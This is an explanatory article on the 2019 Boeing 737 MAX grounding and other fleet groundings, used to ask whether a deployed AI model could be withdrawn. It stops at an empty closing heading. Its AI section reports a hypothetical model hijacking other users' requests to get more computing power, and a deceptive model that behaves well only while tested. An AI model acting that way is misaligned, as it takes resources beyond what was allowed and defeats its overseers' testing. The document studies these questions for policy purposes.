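# The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX and whether a deployed AI model could be withdrawn in the same way

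## How regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle passenger jet that entered airline service in 2017. Two of them crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Within eight days of the second crash, regulators and airlines had grounded every 737 MAX, while the rest of air travel continued. A grounding is an order or decision that stops all aircraft of one type from flying until a stated condition is met. In the United States, the ban lasted twenty months. The case is relevant to artificial intelligence because a widely used model may also turn out to be dangerous, and somebody would then have to decide whether to take it away from the people who rely on it.

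### The two crashes and MCAS

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang, Indonesia, at 6:20 a.m. on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the Java Sea about thirteen minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi and crashed near Bishoftu after six minutes, killing all 157 people on board.

Both aircraft carried flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The fullest technical account of it is in FAA (2020), a review of the aircraft by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. The MAX has larger engines than the 737 before it, mounted higher and farther forward, and in a few unusual situations, such as close to a stall, they make the pilot's control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. Sensors on the fuselage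 measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When the reading passed a threshold in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by as much as 2.5 degrees, which pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the original software used only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have. The pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset the software, which pushed again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabilizer by a set amount from its current position, so the pushes added up until the crew could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

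Pilots could disable MCAS with two cockpit cut-out switches that turn off the stabilizer motor. On the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight, the crew met the same fault, used the switches and landed at the planned destination. The FAA concluded from this that an average crew with no warning could diagnose the failure and handle it using existing procedures. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding rule requiring a correction before an aircraft type may fly or keep flying. The correction was a revised procedure for pilots, and the aircraft stayed in service while Boeing worked on the software.

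That judgement about pilots turned out to be wrong, or at least far too confident. Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the NTSB, the US accident investigator, said after the two crashes that the crews, facing several alarms at once, had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed they would. Other problems contributed alongside MCAS. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators blamed mechanical problems and inadequate pilot training as well as the design. The Lion Air aircraft's sensor had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and nobody had noticed.

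### From 10 to 18 March

The Ethiopian aircraft crashed on a Sunday, and Ethiopian Airlines parked its remaining MAX jets the same day. On Monday 11 March, China became the first country to act when its regulator told Chinese airlines to stop flying the type by six that evening. Indonesia followed nine hours later. Some airlines acted without an order, including the Brazilian carrier Gol, which suspended its MAX flights on Monday, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Says Boeing 737 Max is Airworthy Despite 2nd Crash* (2019). Brazil's regulator did not act until Wednesday.

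The FAA, by contrast, did not ground the aircraft on 11 March. In its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), issued to foreign regulators that day, the FAA acknowledged that outside reports were comparing the crash to Lion Air's, but said it did not yet have the data to draw conclusions or take action. The notice also listed changes to MCAS that the FAA expected to make mandatory by April, covering how the software activated, how it used the sensor signal, and how large a command it could give. The agency therefore already knew of a weakness in the design and had a repair on the way, but did not know whether that weakness had caused the second crash, which killed 157 people.

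On Tuesday 12 March, Singapore, Australia, India, Malaysia and the United Kingdom banned the MAX. Ireland acted before the European regulator did. The Irish Aviation Authority used a 1993 Irish statute to bar the MAX from flying into or out of Irish airspace from 15:00 (*IAA Statement*, 2019). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended the type from 19:00 UTC, with one directive for MAX operations in Europe generally and another for foreign airlines flying there. EASA's *Safety Directive* (2019) explains briefly that investigators were still at an early stage and that EASA could not rule out that the two crashes had similar causes. EASA publicly called the suspension precautionary and said it was too early to draw any conclusion about the cause.

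About three hours after the European suspension took effect, the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, said in a statement (FAA, 2021) that the agency's review had found no systemic performance problems and "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He added that no foreign regulator had supplied data that would warrant action. World of Aviation's *US FAA says no basis to ground Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reported that about half the fleet was already grounded.

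Almost no data had come out of the Ethiopian crash, so regulators disagreed mainly about what to do without it. Some grounded the aircraft until they could rule out a common cause for the two crashes, while others waited to find one before grounding it.

Engineers in the FAA's Seattle office recommended grounding the aircraft during the investigation because the two accidents looked alike to them, according to The Independent's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023), an Associated Press story on a later report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. One engineer had made a preliminary estimate that the chance of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An FAA official told the inspector general that this implied a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. But the engineer never finished the analysis and managers never reviewed it,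 because detailed flight data was lacking, so it is hard to know how far the FAA could have relied on it. According to HSToday, a homeland-security news site, the report found that the FAA had followed its usual process for assessing risk after an accident, which leaves a good deal to engineers' judgement. The report also recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet, which it apparently had not done properly.

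Satellite data and physical evidence from the crash site persuaded the FAA to ground the 737 MAX. Airliners broadcast their position, altitude and speed, and satellites run by a company called Aireon had picked up more of the Ethiopian flight's signal than a ground station had. The FAA received the satellite data on Monday, Boeing and Aireon refined it on Tuesday, and FAA staff studied it into the early hours of Wednesday 13 March. Skift, a travel-industry news site, reported that the FAA said it could not refine the data itself, so it relied on Boeing to clarify evidence against Boeing's own aircraft. On the same Wednesday, physical evidence from the crash site indicated that the aircraft had been in a configuration that would have armed MCAS. The FAA cited this evidence both that day and in its later review, so Skift was not quite right to describe the decision as the first time the FAA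 had grounded a commercial fleet on third-party data alone.

Canada, which had sided with the FAA until then, banned the MAX on Wednesday, citing satellite data. Later that day, President Trump announced the American grounding before the FAA had issued its order. Boeing said it still had full confidence in the aircraft but recommended suspending the entire world fleet. Elwell said, in Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*, that the agency had been determined not to act without data and that the missing information had come together that day.

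The remaining bans were largely a formality. Japan, Mexico and Russia issued theirs on 14 March, Argentina on 16 March, and Algeria and Uruguay on 18 March, by which time no airline was carrying passengers on a MAX. The flight recorders, which the FAA would normally have relied on, did not reach a laboratory in France until 14 March, a day after the American grounding order.

The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation safety body, criticised a "globally haphazard approach" in a statement that Skift quoted. That describes the week fairly, since for two days the same aircraft was legal to fly in some countries and banned in others, and on the Tuesday two Turkish Airlines jets on their way to Britain turned round in the air. The criticism looks weaker now when applied to China and EASA, which moved early. They acted on a suspicion that was confirmed in December 2022, when Ethiopia's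 final report gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, set off by a false sensor reading. Neither regulator could have known this in March 2019.

### The emergency order of 13 March

A grounding order can be short when the law behind it already exists, as the American one was. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) reprints the whole Emergency Order of Prohibition on two pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

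The grounding order's legal basis is two provisions of Title 49 of the US Code. Section 40113(a) lets the FAA Administrator take the actions that aviation safety duties require, including issuing orders. Under Section 46105(c), if the Administrator determines that an emergency exists relating to safety in air commerce, those orders can take effect immediately. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it, but the aircraft are grounded before any review.

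In the order's finding of an emergency, Elwell wrote that the wreckage and the satellite data pointed to some similarities between the accidents that "warrant further investigation of the possibility of a shared cause". He did not find that the aircraft was defective, and the order does not mention MCAS. The FAA had waited for data longer than almost every other regulator, and it grounded the MAX on some evidence of a possible shared cause.

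The order barred airlines with a US operating certificate from flying the two MAX models anywhere, and barred everyone from flying them in US territory. It applied to Boeing only when Boeing itself was flying one. It did not cover a Chinese airline flying between two Chinese cities, so a worldwide grounding took dozens of separate national decisions.

About thirty MAX jets were over the United States when the news broke. The FAA allowed aircraft in flight to continue to their "soonest planned landing" but not to take off again. The agency could also issue special permits to fly aircraft without passengers to storage or a repair base, and experimental certificates so that Boeing could test design changes. Without those exceptions, the jets would have stayed wherever they landed, and nobody could have flown a repaired one to test the repair.

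The fines look small for an industry of this size. An individual or small business faced up to $13,333 per flight, and a pilot up to $1,466. A more serious threat was that the FAA could suspend or revoke a pilot's licence or an airline's permission to operate. It could also go to a federal court to enforce compliance. The order set no end date. It would stand until the Administrator decided that the emergency no longer required it and issued another order rescinding or changing it.

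### The parts of a working grounding

The two-page order was effective because of several conditions that have little to do with MCAS, and these are the ones to look for in any other technology.

Regulators could identify the aircraft. In a further notice on 20 March, the *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), the FAA could give the exact size of the fleet, 387 aircraft, and name all 59 operators. Each aircraft is a large object with a registration. It cannot be copied quickly, and an inspector can examine it at the airport where it is parked.

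Each grounding order also applied to airlines that had to obey it. An airline needs its operating certificate to fly any aircraft, so no airline would risk losing it to keep one type in the air. Each country also controls its own airspace, so other countries can block most of the flights that one country's order doesn't cover. In June 2019, Norwegian tried to fly an empty MAX from Málaga to Stockholm, but Germany refused it entry and the crew had to divert to France.

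The FAA could ground the 737 MAX safely because it could ban new take-offs and let flights already in the air finish. Those flights would end within hours, with landings of the kind crews make every day. An order that shut the aircraft down in mid-flight would have been far more dangerous than the fault it addressed.

Passengers had bought a journey, not a flight on a particular aircraft. When Ireland closed its airspace to the 737 MAX, the country's consumer regulator for air travel, the Commission for Aviation Regulation, reminded passengers in *Temporary Suspension of Boeing 737 Max Aircraft Operations* (2019) that an airline that cancelled a flight had to offer re-routing, as soon as possible or at a later date. This right was useful only if other aircraft were available to fly the route, and mostly they were.

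Finally, the grounding could be reversed. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, once it had approved redesigned software and new pilot training. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the steps involved. Other countries made their own decisions. Being able to reverse a grounding probably matters as much when it is imposed as when it is lifted. Officials will want far stronger evidence before they sign an order they can't reverse, because a mistaken one would destroy the product rather than cause months of disruption.

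### What an AI model is, and how software calls one

An AI model that answers questions or writes computer code consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. The company that develops a model and offers it to users is its provider. A hosted model runs on servers controlled by the provider or its cloud partners, and users reach it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights the provider has published, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. Withdrawing a model, the counterpart of grounding an aircraft, means taking a deployed model out of service for all its users, temporarily or permanently.

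People often use AI models by typing into a chat window, but much of the use comes from companies' software calling a hosted model directly. The software sends a request over the internet with the name of the model, the text to work on and a key that identifies the customer. The provider's servers run the model and return an answer for the software to use. An insurer might sort its incoming claims this way all day. If the provider switches that model off, the next request returns an error message, and the sorting stops unless a programmer has already set the software to try another model.

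## Why air travel could do without the MAX

An airline that loses an aircraft type overnight is in much the same position as the insurer whose model has stopped responding, because the work continues only if something else can do it. When the MAX was grounded in March 2019, other aircraft could mostly cover its flights. The usual explanation, which is largely right, is that the MAX was a small part of a large system with spare seats. But the spare seats ran short sooner than the averages suggest, and covering the gap cost Boeing and the airlines billions of dollars.

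### A small fleet, caught early

Airlines had scheduled just under 700,000 flights worldwide for the week of the grounding, and 6,548 of them, about 0.9%, were on a MAX, according to figures from the aviation data firm OAG reported in the BBC's *Boeing grounded*. OAG's John Grant thought other aircraft could cover the loss "for quite a long period of time". The FAA counted 387 aircraft in the MAX fleet. FlightGlobal's *More than a third of global 737 Max fleet grounded* reported 385 deliveries, with 14 of those aircraft already in storage for other reasons and 371 in service.

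The MAX's share of flights varied by airline. *How U.S. Airlines Are Reacting to the Grounding* (Dobush, 2019) reports that the MAX flew 40 of United's 4,800 daily flights, 85 of American's 6,700, and a little under 5% of Southwest's 4,000. The MAX also made up about 5% of the fleet at Southwest, its largest operator, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine.

These shares were small partly because the flaw was discovered so early. The MAX had been in service for less than two years, and airlines had ordered more than 4,500 of them. Southwest had 34 when the FAA grounded the plane. It had expected to own 75 by the end of 2019 and to receive another 38 in 2020 (Southwest Airlines, 2020). That would have made 113 aircraft, or roughly 15% of a fleet of about 750. Grounding the MAX for the same defect at the end of 2020 would have removed three times as large a share of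 Southwest's fleet.

### What airlines did, and what it cost

In the first days, airlines swapped in other aircraft where they could and cancelled the remaining flights. United said it would change aircraft or rebook passengers automatically. American offered passengers on cancelled flights a full refund or another route to their destination, and Southwest let them rebook within 14 days of the original date without a fee or fare difference. BloombergQuint's *Boeing's Grounded 737 Max* says Southwest was cancelling about 130 flights a day, mentions airlines leasing aircraft, and judges that travellers had suffered little.

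Most people expected the grounding to last weeks or perhaps a few months. When it lasted longer, airlines had to change their plans as well as their schedules. Southwest postponed 7 of the 18 aircraft retirements it had planned for 2019. It closed its operation at Newark and cut flights elsewhere to keep expanding in Hawaii. Its capacity shrank by 1.6% that year, although it had planned to grow by nearly 5%. American Airlines cancelled about 10,000 flights in the last quarter of 2019 alone (American Airlines, 2020). AFAR's *Grounded Boeing Max Jets Could Mean Higher Summer Airfares* put the US loss at about 200 flights and 35,000 seats a day in the peak summer season, and warned that airlines would have less in reserve when storms closed a hub airport.

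Airlines could not realistically buy replacements. Airbus makes the closest equivalent, the A320neo, but had no spare capacity to build more, as The Economist's *Airlines may be underestimating the cost of the 737 MAX groundings* pointed out. Airlines therefore had to use aircraft they already owned or could hire, and these were mostly older and burned more fuel.

The best evidence on how this affected passengers comes from a study of fares, *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* (Divakaruni and Navarro, 2025). Divakaruni and Navarro combined flight-tracking data with a 10% sample of US domestic tickets from 2018 and 2019. For each airline and route, they measured the share of flight hours the MAX had flown before the grounding. They then compared fare changes on routes where that share was larger with those on routes where the airline had never used the MAX.

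On the routes where Southwest had used the MAX, its fares rose by an average of about 1.7%, or $4, though the MAX had flown only about a tenth of the hours on those routes. For a route that Southwest had flown entirely with the MAX, the estimated rise is about $41, compared with about $8 per passenger in extra operating cost. Divakaruni and Navarro attribute the difference to scarcity. Southwest was already using its aircraft heavily, so each remaining one became more valuable. American and United had more idle aircraft, of more types, and their fares rose only about in line with costs. The Southwest figure is approximate, since it falls by about half when the comparison also controls for fixed differences between routes. But a rise makes sense, because Southwest flew only 737s. Relying on one type keeps training and maintenance cheap but leaves an airline vulnerable when something goes wrong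 with that type. Fortunately for Southwest, its older 737s did not carry the faulty software.

The airlines' own accounts show larger sums. Southwest estimated that the grounding cut its 2019 operating income by $828 million, more than a third of it in the last three months, though it still made a net profit of $2.3 billion. American lost at least $540 million in pretax income, according to *American Settles With Boeing for Massive Income Hit* (Schlangenstein, 2020). Before the grounding ended, OAG estimated that airlines worldwide had lost nearly 41 million seats and $4.1 billion in revenue (TravelPulse, *Cost Of Boeing 737 Max Grounding Exceeds $4 Billion*). OAG's figure for Southwest was only $290 million. The two Southwest figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that the worldwide total is too low.

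Passengers could fly on other planes, and airlines could use them at a higher cost, but Boeing had no substitute for the MAX. It also ended up paying for a good part of the airlines' costs. By January 2020 it had taken a $5 billion after-tax charge to compensate its customers, according to CBS News, and much of Southwest's share came as lower prices on future aircraft. Divakaruni and Navarro cite an estimate of $21 billion for Boeing's fines, compensation and legal fees, and up to $60 billion more in indirect losses from cancelled orders.

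### How many seats can disappear

A simple calculation shows why a loss of 1% or 5% was bearable. Suppose that airlines offer N seats and fill a fraction L of them, so that LN people are travelling. If a regulator withdraws a share s of the seats, (1 − s)N remain. Everyone can still travel only if

(1 − s)N ≥ LN, or s ≤ 1 − L.

Southwest filled 83.1% of its seats in the last quarter of 2019, so L is about 0.83 and the limit is 17%. If the share of seats withdrawn, s, is below the limit, the remaining aircraft become fuller, and the average share of seats filled rises to L/(1 − s). Withdrawing 1% of seats raises the average from 83% to 83.8%, and withdrawing 5% raises it to 87.4%. At 17% every remaining seat is taken, and beyond that some passengers cannot fly.

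The formula wrongly treats all seats as interchangeable. An empty seat to Denver doesn't help someone going to Honolulu. The Canadian airline WestJet had 13 MAX jets, 7% of its fleet, which is well within the limit. Yet according to Fortune (2019), it expected to find seats for only about 86% of the passengers booked on those jets, and to cover about 75% of the flights with other aircraft.

Averages also hide the busy days. If aircraft are 95% full over a holiday weekend, an airline can lose only 5% of its seats that weekend and still carry everyone, and Southwest lost about that much. Southwest's aircraft were slightly emptier at the end of 2019 than a year earlier, although it had fewer of them. It had little time to rewrite its schedule, so it flew roughly the same timetable every week through the holidays, with more flights than it wanted in quiet periods and fewer in busy ones.

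Crews also limit which planes an airline can substitute, because a pilot trained on one type needs more training to fly another. Southwest largely avoided this problem because its pilots could also fly the older 737s.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, though, because it assumes that the other aircraft offer no more seats than before. Airlines can fly those aircraft for more hours a day, keep old ones past their retirement date, or hire extra ones. These measures take time and money, and each can add only a limited number of seats. The 17% is best read as a rough indication of the point at which a grounding would leave some passengers without seats, as well as causing expense and inconvenience.

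### Groundings at other levels of dependence

If substitutes explain why the MAX grounding was tolerable, groundings of more important aircraft should have hurt more, and regulators might have avoided them or kept them short. Four other cases give some evidence on this.

| Aircraft and date | Number affected | Dependence | What allowed flights to resume | Time out of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
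| DC-10, 1979 | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Action on cracked engine mountings | Some weeks, into July |
| 737 MAX, March 2019 | 387 | 1% of world flights, 5% of Southwest's fleet | New software and pilot training | 20 months in the US |
| 737 MAX 9, January 2024 | 171 | Nearly 30% of Alaska Airlines' 737s | Inspection of a panel in the fuselage | About three weeks |
| MD-11 freighter, November 2025 | About 50 at the two main operators | 9% of UPS's fleet, 4% of FedEx's | A new bearing and more inspections | Six months at FedEx, permanent at UPS |
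| A320 family, November 2025 | About 6,000 | About half of all A320-family jets | A return to earlier software | A few hours for many aircraft |

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10, a large three-engined jet made by McDonnell Douglas, lost its left engine during take-off and crashed seconds later. The crash is still the deadliest air accident in the United States. According to the Seattle television station KING 5, investigators blamed improper maintenance, and the FAA grounded the type after inspectors found cracks in other DC-10s. The DC-10's share of American seats at the time is hard to establish, so the case is little help in judging how much air travel depended on it. But it shows that a grounding can be short when engineers can find the fault by inspection. The FAA's next grounding, of the Boeing 787 in 2013 for overheating batteries, lasted three months.

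Alaska Airlines is a much better test. On 5 January 2024 a section of fuselage blew out of one of its MAX 9s, a longer version of the aircraft, at about 16,000 feet. Nobody was seriously injured. The next day the FAA ordered the grounding and inspection of about 171 of the 215 MAX 9s in service worldwide, according to *FAA responds to Alaska Airlines incident with temporary grounding* (Schlangenstein, Johnsson and colleagues, 2024). MAX 9s made up 65 of Alaska's 227 Boeing 737s, a share well above the 17% in the calculation above, and the airline had scheduled more than 5,000 MAX 9 flights that month. By that calculation it could not carry everyone, and the cancellations affected tens of thousands of customers. The FAA ordered the grounding despite the disruption, and Alaska had already grounded its own MAX 9s before the order.

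The MD-11 is a freighter, and parcels are easier to re-route than people. On 4 November 2025 an engine came off a UPS MD-11 during take-off from Louisville, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. UPS and FedEx parked their MD-11s, Boeing recommended that every operator do the same, and on 8 November the FAA required it. Duster (2025), in *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded*, found experts worried about the approaching holidays, and one said that packages could be late if the grounding lasted more than a week or two. *MD-11 Cargo Planes Return to Air After Deadly UPS Crash in Louisville* puts UPS's 26 MD-11s at 9% of its fleet. They were closer to 5% of the more than 500 aircraft that UPS told Duster it uses, but that total presumably includes some it hires.

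The MD-11 grounding lasted through the holidays, but FreightWaves' *FedEx anticipates MD-11 aircraft return in spring period* reported few delays. FedEx had been flying 25 MD-11s. It moved their loads to its other aircraft, hired space from other carriers, rescheduled maintenance and used more trucks, according to Air Cargo News. FedEx had expected the grounding to cost about $150 million in the quarter to February, but it cost $120 million, according to Cargo Facts' *FedEx MD-11F grounding impact lower than expected as Q3 results remain strong* (2026).

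UPS never flew its MD-11s again. It was already replacing them with newer Boeing 767s, and it retired all 26 before the end of 2025, writing off $137 million after tax, according to Ostrower in *UPS Airlines has retired the grounded MD-11 freighter from its fleet*. FedEx wanted to return its MD-11s to service, and it resumed flights in May 2026, after the FAA approved Boeing's plan to replace a bearing that helps hold the engine to the wing. Only four were flying by late June, according to Supply Chain Dive. The effect of the same grounding order thus depended on how soon each company had been planning to manage without the aircraft.

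The A320 order potentially affected around 6,000 aircraft, far more than the MAX grounding. A JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark had pitched down without any command from the pilots, injuring at least 15 people. On 28 November, at the end of Thanksgiving week, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on, and asked airlines to take immediate precautionary action. European and American regulators made the correction compulsory. If they had grounded all these aircraft for as long as the MAX, airlines could not have found nearly enough substitutes.

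For most of the affected Airbus A320s, the fix was to reload an earlier version of the software. This took two or three hours on many jets, according to the travel writer Stewart (2025), in *Is The Airbus A320 Having Its Boeing 737-MAX Moment?*. American Airlines first thought that more than 340 of its aircraft needed the change, then cut the number to 209, and had fewer than 150 left by the Friday evening. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide still needed it. The disruption was brief. Jetstar, in Australia, cancelled about 90 flights, and the Colombian airline Avianca stopped taking bookings until 8 December, as AirData News reported.

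### Whether regulators go easier on larger fleets

The A320 order in the table covered 6,000 jets and was over for most of them within a weekend, while the MAX order covered 387 and lasted twenty months. The A320 order was short because the repair was quick, not because regulators were gentler with the aircraft people need most. It effectively grounded the affected jets. They could not carry passengers until mechanics had corrected them, and the FAA allowed only limited flights without passengers to get them to a maintenance base.

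In these cases too, the length of the grounding matched the difficulty of the repair much more closely than the size of the fleet. The MAX 9 needed an inspection and was back in service in about three weeks, even though it made up nearly a third of Alaska's 737s. The MD-11 mattered far less to its operators but was grounded for six months, because Boeing had to work out a repair and the FAA had to approve it. The original MAX needed redesigned software and new pilot training.

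The FAA's formal methods do not favour large fleets either. When a problem looks urgent, the agency acts first and completes the analysis later, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. For less urgent problems, it calculates the expected number of accidents using inputs that include how much the fleet flies, and more flying means more expected accidents. At the MAX's rate of 6,548 flights a week, a defect that causes one crash in every million flights would cause a crash roughly every three years. In a fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying as often as a MAX, the same defect would cause a crash roughly every ten weeks. By this calculation, a regulator should act sooner on the larger fleet.

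A high crash estimate does not automatically lead to a grounding, however. In 2018 the FAA calculated that the MAX's flaw, left uncorrected, would cause 15.4 crashes over the life of the whole fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Any estimate above 0.02 requires at least an airworthiness directive. The FAA went no further than the directive it had issued after the Lion Air crash, even though the world could easily have spared the fleet. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that dependence makes regulators lenient, and the FAA's confidence in pilots explains the choice better.

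Officials give some weight to disruption. A draft FAA policy treats calculated risk as one of several factors. In AeroSafety World's *Risk-Based Decision Making* (2015), an FAA inspector responsible for United Airlines described a new approach in which the agency would avoid inconveniencing passengers if it could keep flights safe another way. He was discussing enforcement against airlines, such as grounding a fleet when another correction would be enough, not design faults with no available fix. But officials probably consider passengers in those cases too.

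Regulators have good reason to consider the size of a fleet before grounding it. A larger fleet makes a defect more dangerous, but it also makes a grounding more disruptive. The expected number of crashes grows in proportion to the flying. The disruption grows slowly while other aircraft have empty seats to absorb passengers, then steeply once those seats run out. A regulator would have far more reason to look for an alternative to grounding if the defective aircraft carried 40% of all passengers than if they carried 5%.

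None of these cases shows what would happen if a type that most airlines depend on had a fault that took a year or more to correct. The MAX and the MD-11 took a long time to repair, but their fleets were small. The A320 fleet was huge, but the repair was quick. Regulators would probably look for a partial measure first, such as a revised procedure for pilots or a limit on the conditions in which the aircraft may fly. The FAA tried a revised procedure for the MAX in November 2018, and the second crash followed four months later.

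## Three answers to whether a deployed AI model could be grounded

Nobody has had to withdraw, at short notice, an AI model that most companies had built their work around, just as no regulator has had to ground an indispensable aircraft for long. People who ask whether it could be done therefore argue from how the technology works and how organisations use it. Some conclude that a hosted model is easier to ground than an aircraft. Others conclude that nobody could in practice withdraw a model that has been in wide use for long enough. A third answer is that withdrawal is possible, but an improvised one can do more harm than good.

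### Why a hosted model might be easier to ground than an aircraft

The optimistic argument has four premises:

1. One provider, with its cloud partners, controls every copy of a hosted model and can stop them all. Grounding the MAX took dozens of national decisions.
2. Nothing is in mid-air. The provider can refuse new requests and let the ones already running finish, and most of those take seconds or minutes.
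3. An older model can take over. A customer only has to change the name in its requests to bring in a fallback model, meaning one that handles requests when the first choice is unavailable.
4. The provider keeps the weights and can switch the model back on, so a mistaken withdrawal costs some disruption and not the product itself.

If all this is right, a provider could withdraw a hosted model faster and more completely than regulators grounded the MAX. It could also reasonably act on weaker evidence, because a mistaken withdrawal would do little harm.

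O'Brien, Ee and Williams, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made an early case in *Deployment corrections* (2023) that providers should be ready to withdraw a deployed model. They argued from the limits of testing before release, not from a comparison with aircraft. The tests are immature, a model may behave differently once it is connected to other systems, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Users may also find ways to make a released model more capable, such as by giving it new tools. They therefore recommended that providers prepare measures ranging from blocking one user to shutting the model down, and decide in advance who has the authority to use them.

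One of the paper's hypothetical cases suggests a company could decide to shut down a model in about four hours, while the FAA took three days to ground the MAX. The model has been public for a week when, at one in the morning, about 15% of its answers stop matching the questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that somebody is hijacking requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows a written plan and shuts the model down without knowing the cause. The company later finds that the model had been taking over other users' requests to get more computing power.

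The first difficulty appears in the same story, where the company does not bring back an older model because the older ones might behave in the same way. A flaw shared by the withdrawn system and its intended substitute would remove the easy replacement that the optimistic argument relies on. Southwest avoided this problem in 2019 because its older 737s did not have MCAS. For customers in critical fields, O'Brien and colleagues also recommended other fallbacks, including ordinary software and human staff, and they wanted contracts to require such plans.

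Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days, before anyone had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues also worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once many applications relied on it, and expected the problem to grow as models gained more users and more sensitive uses. A shutdown could break customers' software and, in some industries, lead to deaths.

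Withdrawing a model could also lose the provider money, because customers may leave for a competitor that has kept a similar model running. A contract that guarantees a minimum level of service could push a provider to restore a dangerous model too early. Open-weight models may also soon reach the same level of ability, in which case the withdrawal will only have delayed the danger. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weight models from their proposal because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable", and they recognized that a provider would probably lose control of stolen copies too.

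Apart from shared flaws and copies outside the provider's control, most of these obstacles affect a provider's willingness to withdraw a model more than its ability to do so. A government order that applied to every provider would make each less afraid of losing customers to a rival, but customers would still depend on the model.

### Why an entrenched model might stay in service

Dependence is the starting point of the pessimistic answer. An entrenched model is one in use long enough, and widely enough, that many organisations have built workflows around it. The argument that nobody could withdraw such a model has no single author, but at its strongest it goes roughly like this:

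1. The longer a model stays in service, the more dependent workflows organisations build, meaning processes that fail or degrade when the model is unavailable.
2. No alternative fleet is waiting. Other models may lack the computing capacity for the extra requests, may answer differently enough to break customers' software, or may have the same flaw.
3. Some of the work cannot pause, and the staff who once did it by hand have left or lost the skill.
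4. Authority is scattered among providers, cloud companies and national governments, and whoever gives the order will take the blame for the disruption.
5. The harm from switching the model off is immediate and certain, while the harm from leaving it on is usually a matter of probability.

So by the time the evidence against the model is strong enough to justify withdrawing it, withdrawal is still technically possible, but the consequences would be worse than any company or official will accept.

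Part of this argument dates from 1980, when David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described a "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Once everyone could see the pollution, change had become difficult, because technologies come to depend on one another and changing one means changing many others.

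By this standard, regulators were lucky with the MAX, whose flaw came to light while the fleet was still small.

Collingridge thought control was still possible, a point that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also makes in applying his dilemma to AI. He advised preferring decisions that people can reverse quickly and cheaply, and keeping several options open, for example by relying on many small units instead of a few large ones. Croy objected that this flexibility costs money, and that early in a technology's life nobody can tell how much of it is worth buying. A company deciding whether to pay for a tested fallback model has the same problem, because the cost is clear but the benefit depends on a withdrawal that may never happen.

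Some recent work on AI is more pessimistic than Collingridge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even slow progress in AI could lead to an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Two of the mechanisms it describes would make work that depends on AI harder to pause. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind competitors that do not, and firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes closer to the pessimistic conclusion. It compares AI infrastructure with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, and predicts that using the off switch will become increasingly harmful.

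But both works are about dependence on AI as a whole, and neither discusses withdrawing a single model. The world could not have grounded every airliner for twenty months, yet it managed without the MAX. Similarly, a company that could not operate without AI might still give up one model if another did the work well enough. So without its premise about substitutes, the pessimistic argument shows only that nobody could switch off all the models at once.

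A more modest version is easier to defend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people may still be able to shut down advanced AI yet find it hard to control. As AI spreads through infrastructure and institutions, stopping a dangerous system may require coordination among several bodies, alternatives that do not depend on it, and a clear idea of which harms a shutdown can still prevent.

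The most direct prediction about a single model comes from Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at Corridor, an AI security start-up. In Hendrix's interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (2026), he expected serious outages around the world if Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the American company Anthropic, suddenly disappeared. Most companies cannot automatically switch to another provider, he said, and those that can have not tested what happens when they do. This suggests perhaps a bad week or two, which would not deter every government from ordering a withdrawal, since the US government had just ordered one.

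### How an improvised withdrawal could do harm

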